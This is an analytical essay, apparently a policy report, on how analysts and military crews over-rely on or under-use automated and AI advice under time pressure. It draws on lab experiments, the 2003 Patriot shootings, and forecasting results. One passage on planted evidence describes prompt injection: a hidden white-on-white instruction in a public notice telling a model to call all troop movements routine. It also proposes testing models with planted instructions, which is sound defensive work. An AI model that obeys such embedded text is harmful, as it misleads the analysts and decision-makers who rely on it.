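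The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If leaving a machine's error in place does ten times as much harm as spoiling a right answer, and the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the reviewer breaks even by correcting 2.7 per cent of its errors instead of 27 per cent. This supports having a person confirm a missile warning before it reaches a general, even if she sometimes delays a true one, provided that the delay does much less harm than a mistaken strike.

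An agency can estimate *a* and *d* for factual claims by planting errors in old papers and asking analysts to review them. It should give the analysts as little time as they would have in a crisis, because someone who finds most of the errors in an afternoon may find few in half an hour.

### Why time pressure has different effects

Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier laboratory studies found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less. This may be partly because a hurried reviewer who accepts more of the machine's answers changes fewer right ones, which raises *a* in the formula, and corrects fewer wrong ones, which lowers *d*.

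Suppose an analyst reviewing a machine's answers keeps 90 per cent of the right ones and corrects 50 per cent of the wrong ones when she has enough time, but keeps 97 per cent and corrects 20 per cent under time pressure. The pressure raises final accuracy from 86 to 89.3 per cent if the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, but lowers it from 74 to 66.2 per cent if the machine is right 60 per cent of the time.

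*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an experiment by Rice and Keller (2009) in which something like this seems to have happened. People with enough time tended to ignore advice from highly reliable automation and did worse than the automation would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the advice and did at least as well as the automation. The result is encouraging only for tasks, such as counting aircraft, on which an agency already knows that its software is highly reliable.

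The order of work also matters. Accepting the machine's advice is quickest when it comes first, but a person who has already answered can save time by keeping her answer. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, used spatial reasoning and counting tasks to separate the time people had to form a first answer from the time they had to weigh the AI's suggestion. The effect of shortening the first period depended on the task. In the second period, people with less time were less likely to follow the AI. A rushed analyst who has already written "unlikely" may therefore ignore a good warning from the tool. This error differs from automation bias and needs a different remedy.

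Researchers also measure different things. Some record how far people move towards the AI's answer, whether or not it is right. Others count how often people agree with it when it is wrong, or how often they abandon a right answer. In the pathology study, which took both measures from the same people and images, the countdown moved people further towards the AI's answer but did not change how often they abandoned a right answer.

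Finally, a countdown of a few seconds is an unusual kind of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists feel pressure from the volume of specimens, and that their participants may have reacted differently from people in a real clinic. Analysts face time pressure more like that of a clinic. The Norland analyst has two days, but she also has 900 reports and a meeting to prepare for, and she decides which checks to drop. People may also try harder when a mistake has consequences for them. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a trial registered in August 2026, is designed to examine time limits and financial incentives together.

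### Ten or thirty minutes with a language model

Most of these experiments end in a single choice or number, whereas an analyst has to read conflicting documents and write an argument. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) set a task much closer to an analyst's in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They asked 393 members of the American public to act as city councillors. A company had contaminated the town's water and was offering to address the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits. Each participant had seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and had to write an essay justifying a decision. The documents included a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and a government brochure on the chemical.

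Some participants had ten minutes and others had thirty. They could use a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and had all the documents loaded. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, writing errors and repetition.

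| Access to the chatbot | Average essay score, 10 minutes | Average essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given ten minutes did best if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given thirty scored higher if they began on their own. This reversal was statistically significant overall, but the comparisons between individual groups are weaker. In the ten-minute condition, participants with early or continuous access did significantly better than those with late access, but not significantly better than those with no chatbot. In the thirty-minute condition, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. The abstract's claim that early access "impaired" performance when people had enough time is therefore stronger than these tests support.

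Other measures give better evidence that people read less carefully with the chatbot at hand. Among participants with thirty minutes, those who had it throughout recalled the main ideas of about two of the seven documents, while those without it recalled three. They also judged the documents' trustworthiness correctly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for those without it. Describing the credibility of sources is the first of ODNI's nine tradecraft standards, so an analyst who loses track of it loses information her customer needs. Participants' ratings of their own thinking hardly differed between groups, which suggests that they would not have noticed the problem.

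Zhi and colleagues also counted the arguments in each essay that the chatbot had not supplied. Among people who started without the chatbot, those given thirty minutes wrote about two more of these arguments than those given ten. Among people who started with it, the extra twenty minutes added almost none. This looks like anchoring on the chatbot's first answer.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether people catch a language model's errors. In their own tests, the researchers never found the chatbot misrepresenting a document, so participants probably had few false statements to find. The researchers scored participants on how many sound arguments they made, whichever decision they reached. The participants also had no training in weighing sources, and trained analysts might have kept better track of which documents to trust.

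### Remedies and what they cost in time

Analysts who are short of time need a remedy for overreliance that is quick to use. The best-tested one is to have people answer before they see the machine's advice. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, this reduced overreliance under time pressure from 59 to 44 per cent, but volunteers took 55 seconds a puzzle instead of 41. Accuracy was similar either way, because the volunteers avoided more of the AI's mistakes but presumably made more of their own.

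Answering before seeing the AI's advice helped some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who overrelied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half. In an exploratory analysis, answering first raised these people's accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 per cent. The others did about as well when they saw the advice immediately, and they finished sooner. Personality questionnaires barely predicted who would overrely, so an agency would have to test its analysts with planted errors. It could then require the slower method only for the people and questions it helps with.

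The extra time may also depend on the task. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, compared the two orders using X-ray images. According to Swaroop and colleagues, its participants took about the same time in either order. They also mention the drawback that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to correct advice.

Answering first worked badly in the ten-minute version of the city council task. Participants who got the chatbot only at the end had the lowest scores, and 38 per cent of them said they could not use it effectively. They had to work through seven documents on their own first, whereas the alien puzzles fitted on one screen. For the Norland analyst, who has far more than seven documents, a compromise is to let the tool find and summarise reports from the start but withhold its interpretation until she has written down her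 own, which takes a few minutes.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several methods of cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people have to think before they accept its advice. One method has users answer before they see the advice, and another hides the advice until they click to see it. According to Swaroop and colleagues, answering first reduced overreliance in that study, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from cognitive forcing than others did. Methods that demand more thought also take longer. Revealing hidden advice takes only a click, but a hurried analyst can click straight away and gain nothing. Swaroop and colleagues did not test hidden advice under time pressure and list it as a question for later research.

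Explanations seem to help without removing the effect of a deadline. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. A more transparent display made their decisions more accurate, but they still did worse with 12 seconds than with 25. Because the experiment fixed the time for each decision, it cannot show how much longer people would have chosen to spend on the extra information. Similarly, in the alien puzzles, every recommendation came with a reason that volunteers could easily check, but under pressure they still agreed with 59 per cent of the bad recommendations.

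An AI tool's explanation saves an analyst time only if it is quick to check. A link to the exact line in a cable meets that test. But if the tool produces a paragraph on why a military exercise is more plausible than an invasion, the analyst has to read the reports to know whether the paragraph is fair.

Software could also show how uncertain each answer is, so that people check the doubtful ones first. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and marks 20 as doubtful. If the marks are good, those 20 might contain 8 of the 10 errors. A reviewer with the same skill as before (*a* = 0.97, *d* = 0.3) who checks only the marked answers brings accuracy to about 92 per cent. If she checked all 100, she would do five times as much work and reach 90.3 per cent. Checking fewer gives a better result because 97.5 per cent of the unmarked answers are already right, so she would spoil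 more of them than she corrected. If she uses some of the time she saves to check the marked answers more carefully, and corrects 60 per cent of their errors, accuracy reaches about 94 per cent.

These gains disappear if the marks are poor. If the 20 marks were placed at random, the reviewer would barely improve on the machine, and she would have a reason to ignore the other 80 answers. An agency therefore has to test whether the tool is wrong more often when it reports doubt. A related method is to have a program show people an AI's advice only when the AI is more likely than they are to be right. Noti and Chen found that this improved people's predictions of reoffending, according to Swaroop and colleagues. However, people relied more heavily on advice they saw less often. Swaroop and colleagues found the same effect without timers but not with them, perhaps because the timers had already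 made people rely heavily on the AI.

Training takes analysts away from their work for hours or days but does not add to the time they need during a crisis. The evidence that it works is mixed. Simple practice did not cure complacency in the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that organisations favour training and new procedures because they blame missed errors on "over-reliance", although several mechanisms can cause them. Seeing how often an alarm fails may help a person who trusts it too much, but a person who misses a fault because she is doing three jobs needs a lighter workload. The more experienced staff in the pathology study relied less on the AI, but experience takes years to build, and a short course may not have the same effect.

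Giving people more time is a partial remedy. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people with longer to decide drew more on their own knowledge and anchored less on the AI's recommendation. They also cite a study of clinical notes by Levy and colleagues, in which participants spent longer on the cases where the AI was wrong but were still less accurate on them. Extra time helps an analyst most if she already has her own view to compare with the AI's recommendation, or a source she can check.

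## Evidence from military and intelligence work

Many of the volunteers in those experiments had nothing at stake, and the pilots and pathologists who took part were not judging an enemy. Soldiers and analysts train for such decisions. Their training may help them catch a machine's errors or teach them to trust the machine too much, and there is evidence for both.

### Identifying aircraft in seconds

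Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants learned which features to look for, practised on five aircraft with feedback, and then judged ten more. They had ten seconds for each of the easier images and seven for the harder ones, which hid one of the features completely.

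After participants gave each answer, a "team member" usually recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and the advice was right or wrong. Combining these three variables gave eight conditions. In a ninth, participants got no advice and kept their first answer.

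Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it, and combined the three into an index. Their statistical model predicted that people with the lowest scores would change their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

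Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after AI advice, while those with perfect practice scores changed 18 per cent. People who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to whether this algorithm had been tested. If analysts are similar, publishing a tool's test results will do little to persuade those who distrust AI to use it.

These percentages measure how often people switched, whether or not they were right to. The advice was wrong in half of the conditions that included it, so even the "extensively tested" algorithm was presumably right only about half the time. The experiment can therefore show what makes people follow a machine, but it is a poor test of whether they follow it when they should. The top of the curve is also uncertain, because very few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions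 on it correctly.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that a public sample is suitable because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and they see no reason to expect the public to do it differently. That argument doesn't extend to analysts. The participants had learned three visual features a few minutes earlier, whereas the Norland analyst has studied the country for years and can open another report if she doubts the tool. She may also know only a little about AI. These results suggest that her expertise would make her less likely to follow the tool's advice and her limited knowledge of AI would make her more likely to, but the experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

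### The same task at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested whether future officers behave like the public. They gave the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. To measure errors, they used only the easier images, in which participants could check the advice by looking at the aircraft.

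| Measure | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of trials where the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

After adjustment for age, sex, practice score, and attitudes to and background in AI, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the AI into an error. The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the young public hardly distinguished between the two.

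The researchers think military education may explain the difference but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The public sample came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and the comparison rests on only 20 cadet errors. Still, the result is evidence against the worry that military people defer to machines more than civilians do.

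Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This would be important evidence of under-use, but the 45 per cent figure probably exaggerates it. The 702 members of the public each saw five easier aircraft and received AI advice on about 45 per cent of them, or roughly 1,580 trials. The paper analyses 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, and people who were already right had no reason to switch. The cadets were better at the task, so they would have been right at the start more often. The two groups may therefore have differed in how willing they were to accept help, despite the similar rates in the last row.

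### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

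The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The symbol was wrong because the Army had programmed Patriot to recognise anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. Its criteria were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to identify false alarms.

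The crew also had few ways to check what they saw. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had not received the codes for one type of IFF query. The Tornado did not answer the other type, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit instruments did not show. The crew took the lack of a reply as a sign that the aircraft was hostile.

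Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The case is therefore weaker evidence of automation bias than a laboratory error would be, because a crew with working communications might have questioned the same symbol. It also shows that a human decision adds little when the person has only the information the machine supplies.

Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18 soon afterwards, despite a new safeguard. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains what went wrong. After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

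Then electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track on the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found the F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

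An intelligence agency could build the same fault into a drafting tool. If an analyst thinks "approve" means "ready for an editor" but the software then sends the draft to customers, she will release it without knowing, even though the agency has a human in the loop.

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some reason to see the shootings as proof that he was right. But other inquiries support much of his account. The British inquiry criticised the same training. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board also called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise".

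According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the same board called Patriot a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. By Hawley's count, two of its 11 engagements hit allied aircraft. Patriot was therefore usually right when it fired, but wrong often enough that crews needed to doubt it.

### How organisations shape trust

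How much a crew trusts what its screen shows depends partly on decisions its organisation made years earlier. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Patriot with AEGIS, the US Navy's air-defence system for ships. Both systems can identify a target and fire at it unless a person intervenes, but the Army and Navy use them differently.

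| | Patriot (Army) | AEGIS (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Sailors make the decisions where possible |
| Identifying a target | The crew mostly relied on the system's classification | Several qualified sailors work on it, and can do so by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Rote drills that encouraged trust in the system | Warnings that equipment can fail, and emphasis on the sailors' own responsibility |
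| Best-known failure | Crews acted on wrong classifications in 2003 | A crew disregarded correct information in 1988 |

When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. According to Hawley, the mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Crews then used the mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and the apparent success made the Army complacent. Intelligence agencies run a similar risk if they use a tool on intercepts because it did well in tests on news articles.

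In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita. Those crews were formally in the loop, but Hawley concludes that an automated system becomes fully automatic in practice if its crew lacks adequate training.

The Navy's approach did not prevent a disaster either. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to the CSET paper, AEGIS correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The crew were already fighting Iranian ships and had received warnings of an attack. This is the clearest case of under-use in the military evidence, because people under extreme stress did not use correct information from the system.

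The two services' instructions also differed less in an emergency than the table suggests, and a rule that favours human judgement may make little difference when there is no time to exercise it. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might be faulty, but told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they got no correct reply. The Patriot crew acted on much the same assumption when the Tornado did not answer.

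This comparison shows that two organisations can give people very different roles with similar machines. It can't show which service's approach is safer, because the accidents are few, happened 15 years apart and involved different missions. An intelligence agency makes comparable choices when it decides whether a tool opens with a finished draft or a list of sources, whether an analyst must give a reason for rejecting the tool's advice, and how many people look at the result. Training an analyst to be sceptical will achieve less if these choices all encourage her to accept the draft.

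### Claims from Gaza and Iran

Claims about how people review AI-generated targets in more recent wars are harder to use as evidence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that Israeli forces in Gaza used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early reports claimed that people had only seconds to decide on a strike after Lavender proposed a target.

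The researchers think this claim was probably incorrect. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post report, they say that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. Their correction also rests on press reporting, so it does not establish how long reviewers normally took.

The two accounts point to different problems. If reviewers had only seconds, they needed more time. But if commanders accepted a low level of confidence, more time might have changed little, because a reviewer who correctly confirmed that a target met the required level would still have approved many errors. If a system's confidence scores are accurate, about 10 of every 100 people it identifies as combatants with 90 per cent confidence will not be combatants. At 70 per cent confidence, the number is about 30. Similarly, the confidence level an agency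 requires before software sends an alert may affect the number of false alerts more than anything a watch officer does afterwards.

In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with data from many sources, to get information to senior commanders within minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take this account from Bloomberg. It covers Maven's speed but not how often the system was wrong or how often people noticed its errors.

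Maven may also reduce the number of people who could notice mistakes. According to the same researchers, before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Each of the 20 has far more to check, even if they are as careful as the people in the earlier cell.

### Working analysts and under-use

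Intelligence analysts are harder for outsiders to study than cadets. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, reviewed the published literature and noted that agencies keep most of their uses of AI secret. Most of the literature they found concerned the United States. They left automation bias and trust between people and machines to other researchers, so their review does not show when analysts check a tool, rely on it or abandon it.

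One example suggests how much time an agency could lose if its analysts refuse to use a good tool. Blanchard and Taddeo describe a University of Missouri model that searched satellite images of 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for missile sites. It matched human analysts' accuracy of 90 per cent and worked 80 times faster, so a search that took it an hour would take one person two working weeks. On these figures, an analyst who repeated the whole search by hand would be no more accurate. She would do better to spend a day checking the sites the model found and a sample of the areas where it found nothing.

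Under-use is also easier to overlook than overreliance. An editor can find a false claim that an analyst accepted from an AI draft, but the finished paper may contain no trace of a correct warning that the analyst ignored. To detect under-use, an agency would have to keep the suggestions that analysts reject and later check how many were right.

An agency could measure both problems by adapting the West Point experiment. It would give analysts old questions with known answers, record their first answers, and then show them advice that was sometimes wrong. To avoid the difficulty with the cadets' results, it should count only the cases in which the advice contradicted the analyst's first answer. It could then work out how often analysts accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice.

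This would not need a very large study. Suppose untrained analysts accept wrong advice 18 per cent of the time and trained ones 8 per cent, a gap similar to that between the public and the cadets. The agency would need about 175 cases of wrong advice in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Thirty analysts per group with six such cases each would provide 180, although a few more would be prudent because one person's answers tend to be similar.

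### How quickly people learn that they were wrong

Some of the military evidence applies better to watch officers who supervise automatic alerts than to the Norland analyst. In 2004 an Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley considers sustained vigilance of this kind an unrealistic demand. Watch officers face much the same problem, but the Norland analyst has too much to do rather than too little. She also has two days, so she can consult a colleague or look for another source before she commits herself.

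The analyst judging Norland's intentions is less likely than a targeting cell to find out that she was wrong. A cell may learn within minutes that it has hit the wrong vehicle, but nobody may ever be able to score her judgement.

Even in combat, the people who make an error do not always learn of it quickly. Hawley doubts that the crew who shot down the F-18 knew at the time what they had hit. People can also draw the wrong lesson from success. There were reports of near misses with allied aircraft in 1991, but no crew shot one down, and the Army went on to reduce its crews' experience and training. If a system makes a serious error once in every 50 engagements, a crew that has seen 20 engagements has about a 67 per cent chance of having seen no serious errors (0.98²⁰). A crew that had seen none would trust the system too much, even though its trust was based on experience.

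A visible failure can also lead people to rely on a system too little. After Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Within weeks, crews who had trusted the system too much were largely unable to use it, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, and Hawley says it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

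The Army later taught crews that the system could be wrong and showed them how to question its classifications. But it did not make training much longer, and crews still moved on before becoming fully proficient. Hawley reports that similar errors continued in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

Analysts who use AI will get even less feedback from events than those crews did. An agency that plants errors to test how well analysts check the AI's output can provide some feedback by telling them soon afterwards which errors they missed. It should also tell them which correct suggestions they rejected, or they will learn only to distrust the tool.

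## Can AI judge from incomplete and deceptive evidence

Under the formula for review accuracy, the accuracy of an analyst's review depends partly on how good the machine's judgement was before she saw it. On Norland, a model would be judging from evidence that is incomplete, that partly repeats a single source, and that Norland may have partly planted. Each of these faults distorts the estimated probability of an invasion differently, so a model that copes with one may still fail on another.

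### Missing evidence

A lack of reports is useful evidence only if an analyst's sources could have detected the activity. Suppose she initially thinks Norland is as likely as not to invade. If it were preparing to do so, there is an 80 per cent chance that it would have moved blood supplies forward, and it would never do so for an exercise. If satellites spot such supplies nine times in ten, seeing none lowers the probability of invasion from 50 to 22 per cent. If cloud means they spot them only half the time, the probability falls to 38 per cent. If cloud covers the border all week, it stays at 50 per cent because the satellites could not have seen the supplies.

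Analysts ask what collectors looked for as well as what they found. They list the gaps, request new collection and lower their stated confidence. A model that receives only the finished reports cannot tell whether satellites found nothing in clear weather or had their view blocked by cloud. To tell the difference, it needs the record of which satellites passed over, when, and what they could see.

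Software can help analysts find evidence they have not read. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, has a programme called REASON for this purpose. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, a student policy memo by Bokhari, describes a tool that points analysts to relevant information they have not considered, including information that contradicts them, and compares the strengths of competing explanations. Such a tool would help if the railway intercept were in the database, but not if nobody had intercepted the call.

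Language models depend heavily on what they can look up. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of research by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, cites a live test in which removing a system's access to search made its Brier score (lower is better) 3.6 times worse. A model without access to the most closely held reports could lose a similar degree of accuracy. An agency would need to know whether the model's stated confidence would fall as well.

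Forecasting tournaments provide little evidence about whether AI can recognise when it should abstain, because they reward entrants for answering every question. The builder of one successful program estimated that it lost about 150 points by missing ten questions. An analyst can, and sometimes should, tell the adviser that the evidence does not yet support a judgement. Tuning a program to win tournaments does not reward it for abstaining in such cases.

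An agency could test whether a model relies on the evidence it is given by taking a past case, removing the decisive reports and running the model again. The model's probability should move back towards what the remaining evidence supports, and its answer should identify what is missing. If the answer stays the same, the model was not using those reports. The outcome of the case must not be in the model's training data, because instructing a model to ignore what it has learned does not work reliably. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores when models were told to answer as if they lacked such knowledge. A test on Iraq's weapons in 2002 would be worthless, since any current model's training data covers the aftermath. Invented cases, unpublished cases and open questions are safer.

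### Dependent evidence

The Norland colonel said that the troops would go home on Friday, and his remark reached the analyst by several routes. To see how much the repetition matters, suppose she thinks it equally likely that the troops will go home or invade, which gives prior odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that a report like this is three times as likely to appear if they are going home as if they are not. She updates by multiplying:

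odds after both reports = prior odds × strength of the first report × strength of the second report, given the first

The second report's strength depends on whether its source is independent of the colonel. If it comes from a different person with separate knowledge, its strength is still 3. If it only repeats what the colonel said, it would have appeared whether or not he was right, so its strength is 1.

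| What the analyst has | Odds that the troops go home | Probability | ODNI's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reports, one source | 3 to 1 | 75% | Likely |
| Two reports, the second partly independent (strength 1.5) | 4.5 to 1 | 82% | Very likely |
| Two independent reports | 9 to 1 | 90% | Very likely |
| Three independent reports | 27 to 1 | 96% | Almost certain |

If she treats the cable, the allied summary and the newspaper leak as three independent reports, one colonel's remark becomes "almost certain".

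A fluent summary can cause this mistake without containing a false statement. Suppose the first document reads, "A colonel told our diplomat that the troops will leave on Friday", and the second reads, "According to a diplomatic cable, the troops will leave on Friday." A drafting tool condenses them to "Two reports, one from an allied service, indicate that the troops will leave on Friday." Both reports exist and contain this claim, and the citations work. But the tool has dropped the words that linked the second report to the first, and a reader who takes the sentence at face value raises the estimated probability of departure from 75 to 90 per cent. The adviser then reads "very likely" where the evidence supports only "likely". She might reasonably postpone a warning to Estmark if the chance that the troops will stay is one in ten, but issue it if the chance is one in four.

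Analysts address this by tracing each report to its origin, and software can do part of this work. It can match distinctive phrases, follow the reference numbers in cables and group documents that cite one another. A tool should report the number of origins as well as the number of documents. It will still miss links that nobody recorded. For example, if the colonel told a journalist the same story over dinner, the two texts may share no wording, and only someone who knows the two men are friends would suspect a connection.

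### Planted evidence

Deception is more dangerous than repetition because it can make a report worthless as evidence, or even evidence for the opposite of what it says. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the colonel would mention Friday if the troops really were going home, and a 20 per cent chance that he would say it anyway if Norland intends to invade, because nobody has told him the plan. His remark is then three times as likely if the troops are going home, which is the ratio of 3 to 1.

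Now suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that Norland, if it were planning an invasion, would order him to spread the story. The chance of hearing it before an invasion rises from 20 to 44 per cent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), and the probability that the troops will go home drops from 75 to 58 per cent. If such an order is 50 per cent likely, the remark is not evidence either way, and the analyst is back at even odds. At 80 per cent, she should judge an invasion more likely than not after hearing the reassuring remark.

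The calculation depends on how likely Norland is to lie through this man, a probability that no document gives. Analysts estimate it from who controls the channel, whether earlier reports through it proved true, and what Norland would gain if Estmark believed the story. They also look for signs that are hard to fake. A model can list these considerations, perhaps more completely than a tired analyst, but it can apply them only if it has the colonel's history.

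Planted text creates a further risk for software. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. Planting such a sentence is called prompt injection. Norland could publish a dull notice about road closures that includes an instruction to describe all troop movements as routine, printed in white on a white page so that a human reader would never see it. Developers can train models to ignore such commands, but an adversary can test new wordings in private and use only one that works.

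Because the software is fast, an agency can check an assessment by removing each source in turn and running it again. A draft that rests on 60 reports needs 60 more runs, which could finish within the analyst's lunch break. If the probability of invasion stays near 20 per cent in 59 of them but jumps to 45 per cent without the colonel's report, the analyst knows which report to suspect. The tool should remove all reports from the same origin together, because a lie that arrives by three routes can still affect the assessment when only one is removed. An agency can also plant false reports and hidden instructions in its own test files and record how often the model's judgement changes.

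### How well analysts forecast

AI should be compared with working analysts, whose record is better than famous failures such as the Iraq estimate suggest. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. From March 2005 to December 2011, the analysts included numerical probabilities for their forecasts in internal versions of their reports. Two experts from outside the unit later determined the outcomes.

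Of 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes, 94 per cent fell on the correct side of 50 per cent. The average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for giving every event the same probability, equal to how often the events happened overall. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at separating events that happened from those that did not.

The forecasts were also fairly well calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities roughly matched how often events occurred. The typical gap was about 13 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. Moving the probabilities further from 50 per cent, so that 75 per cent became 90 and 25 became 10, cut the gap to under 5 points. The analysts were most cautious about difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes regard this as the lesser fault, since overconfident intelligence usually does more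 harm, but on the American scale these analysts would still have been writing "likely" when their accuracy justified "very likely".

These figures come from one unit in one country, and some of the questions were probably easy. One forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war within six months, which would be a safe forecast for most pairs of countries. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. They could score 2,013 that expressed probabilities in words, and again found them well calibrated but underconfident. The key judgements were as accurate as the rest, which counts against the idea that trivial forecasts inflated the results.

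A more important limit is that forecasting scores cover only some of the judgements analysts make. In the 2014 study, only 60 per cent of the unit's 3,881 judgements were plain forecasts. Another 15 per cent were conditional, such as "if Estmark mobilises, Norland will probably attack", and 25 per cent explained something that had already happened or was still going on. Neither of these kinds was scored, so an AI that matched the analysts on every plain forecast would still be untested on two-fifths of their judgements.

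### How well AI forecasts

AI has almost closed a large gap in public tests that compare it with superforecasters, people who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, or with similar professionals. Metaculus regularly sets a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the best AI programs, or bots, on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the results for the whole series. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won.

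| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
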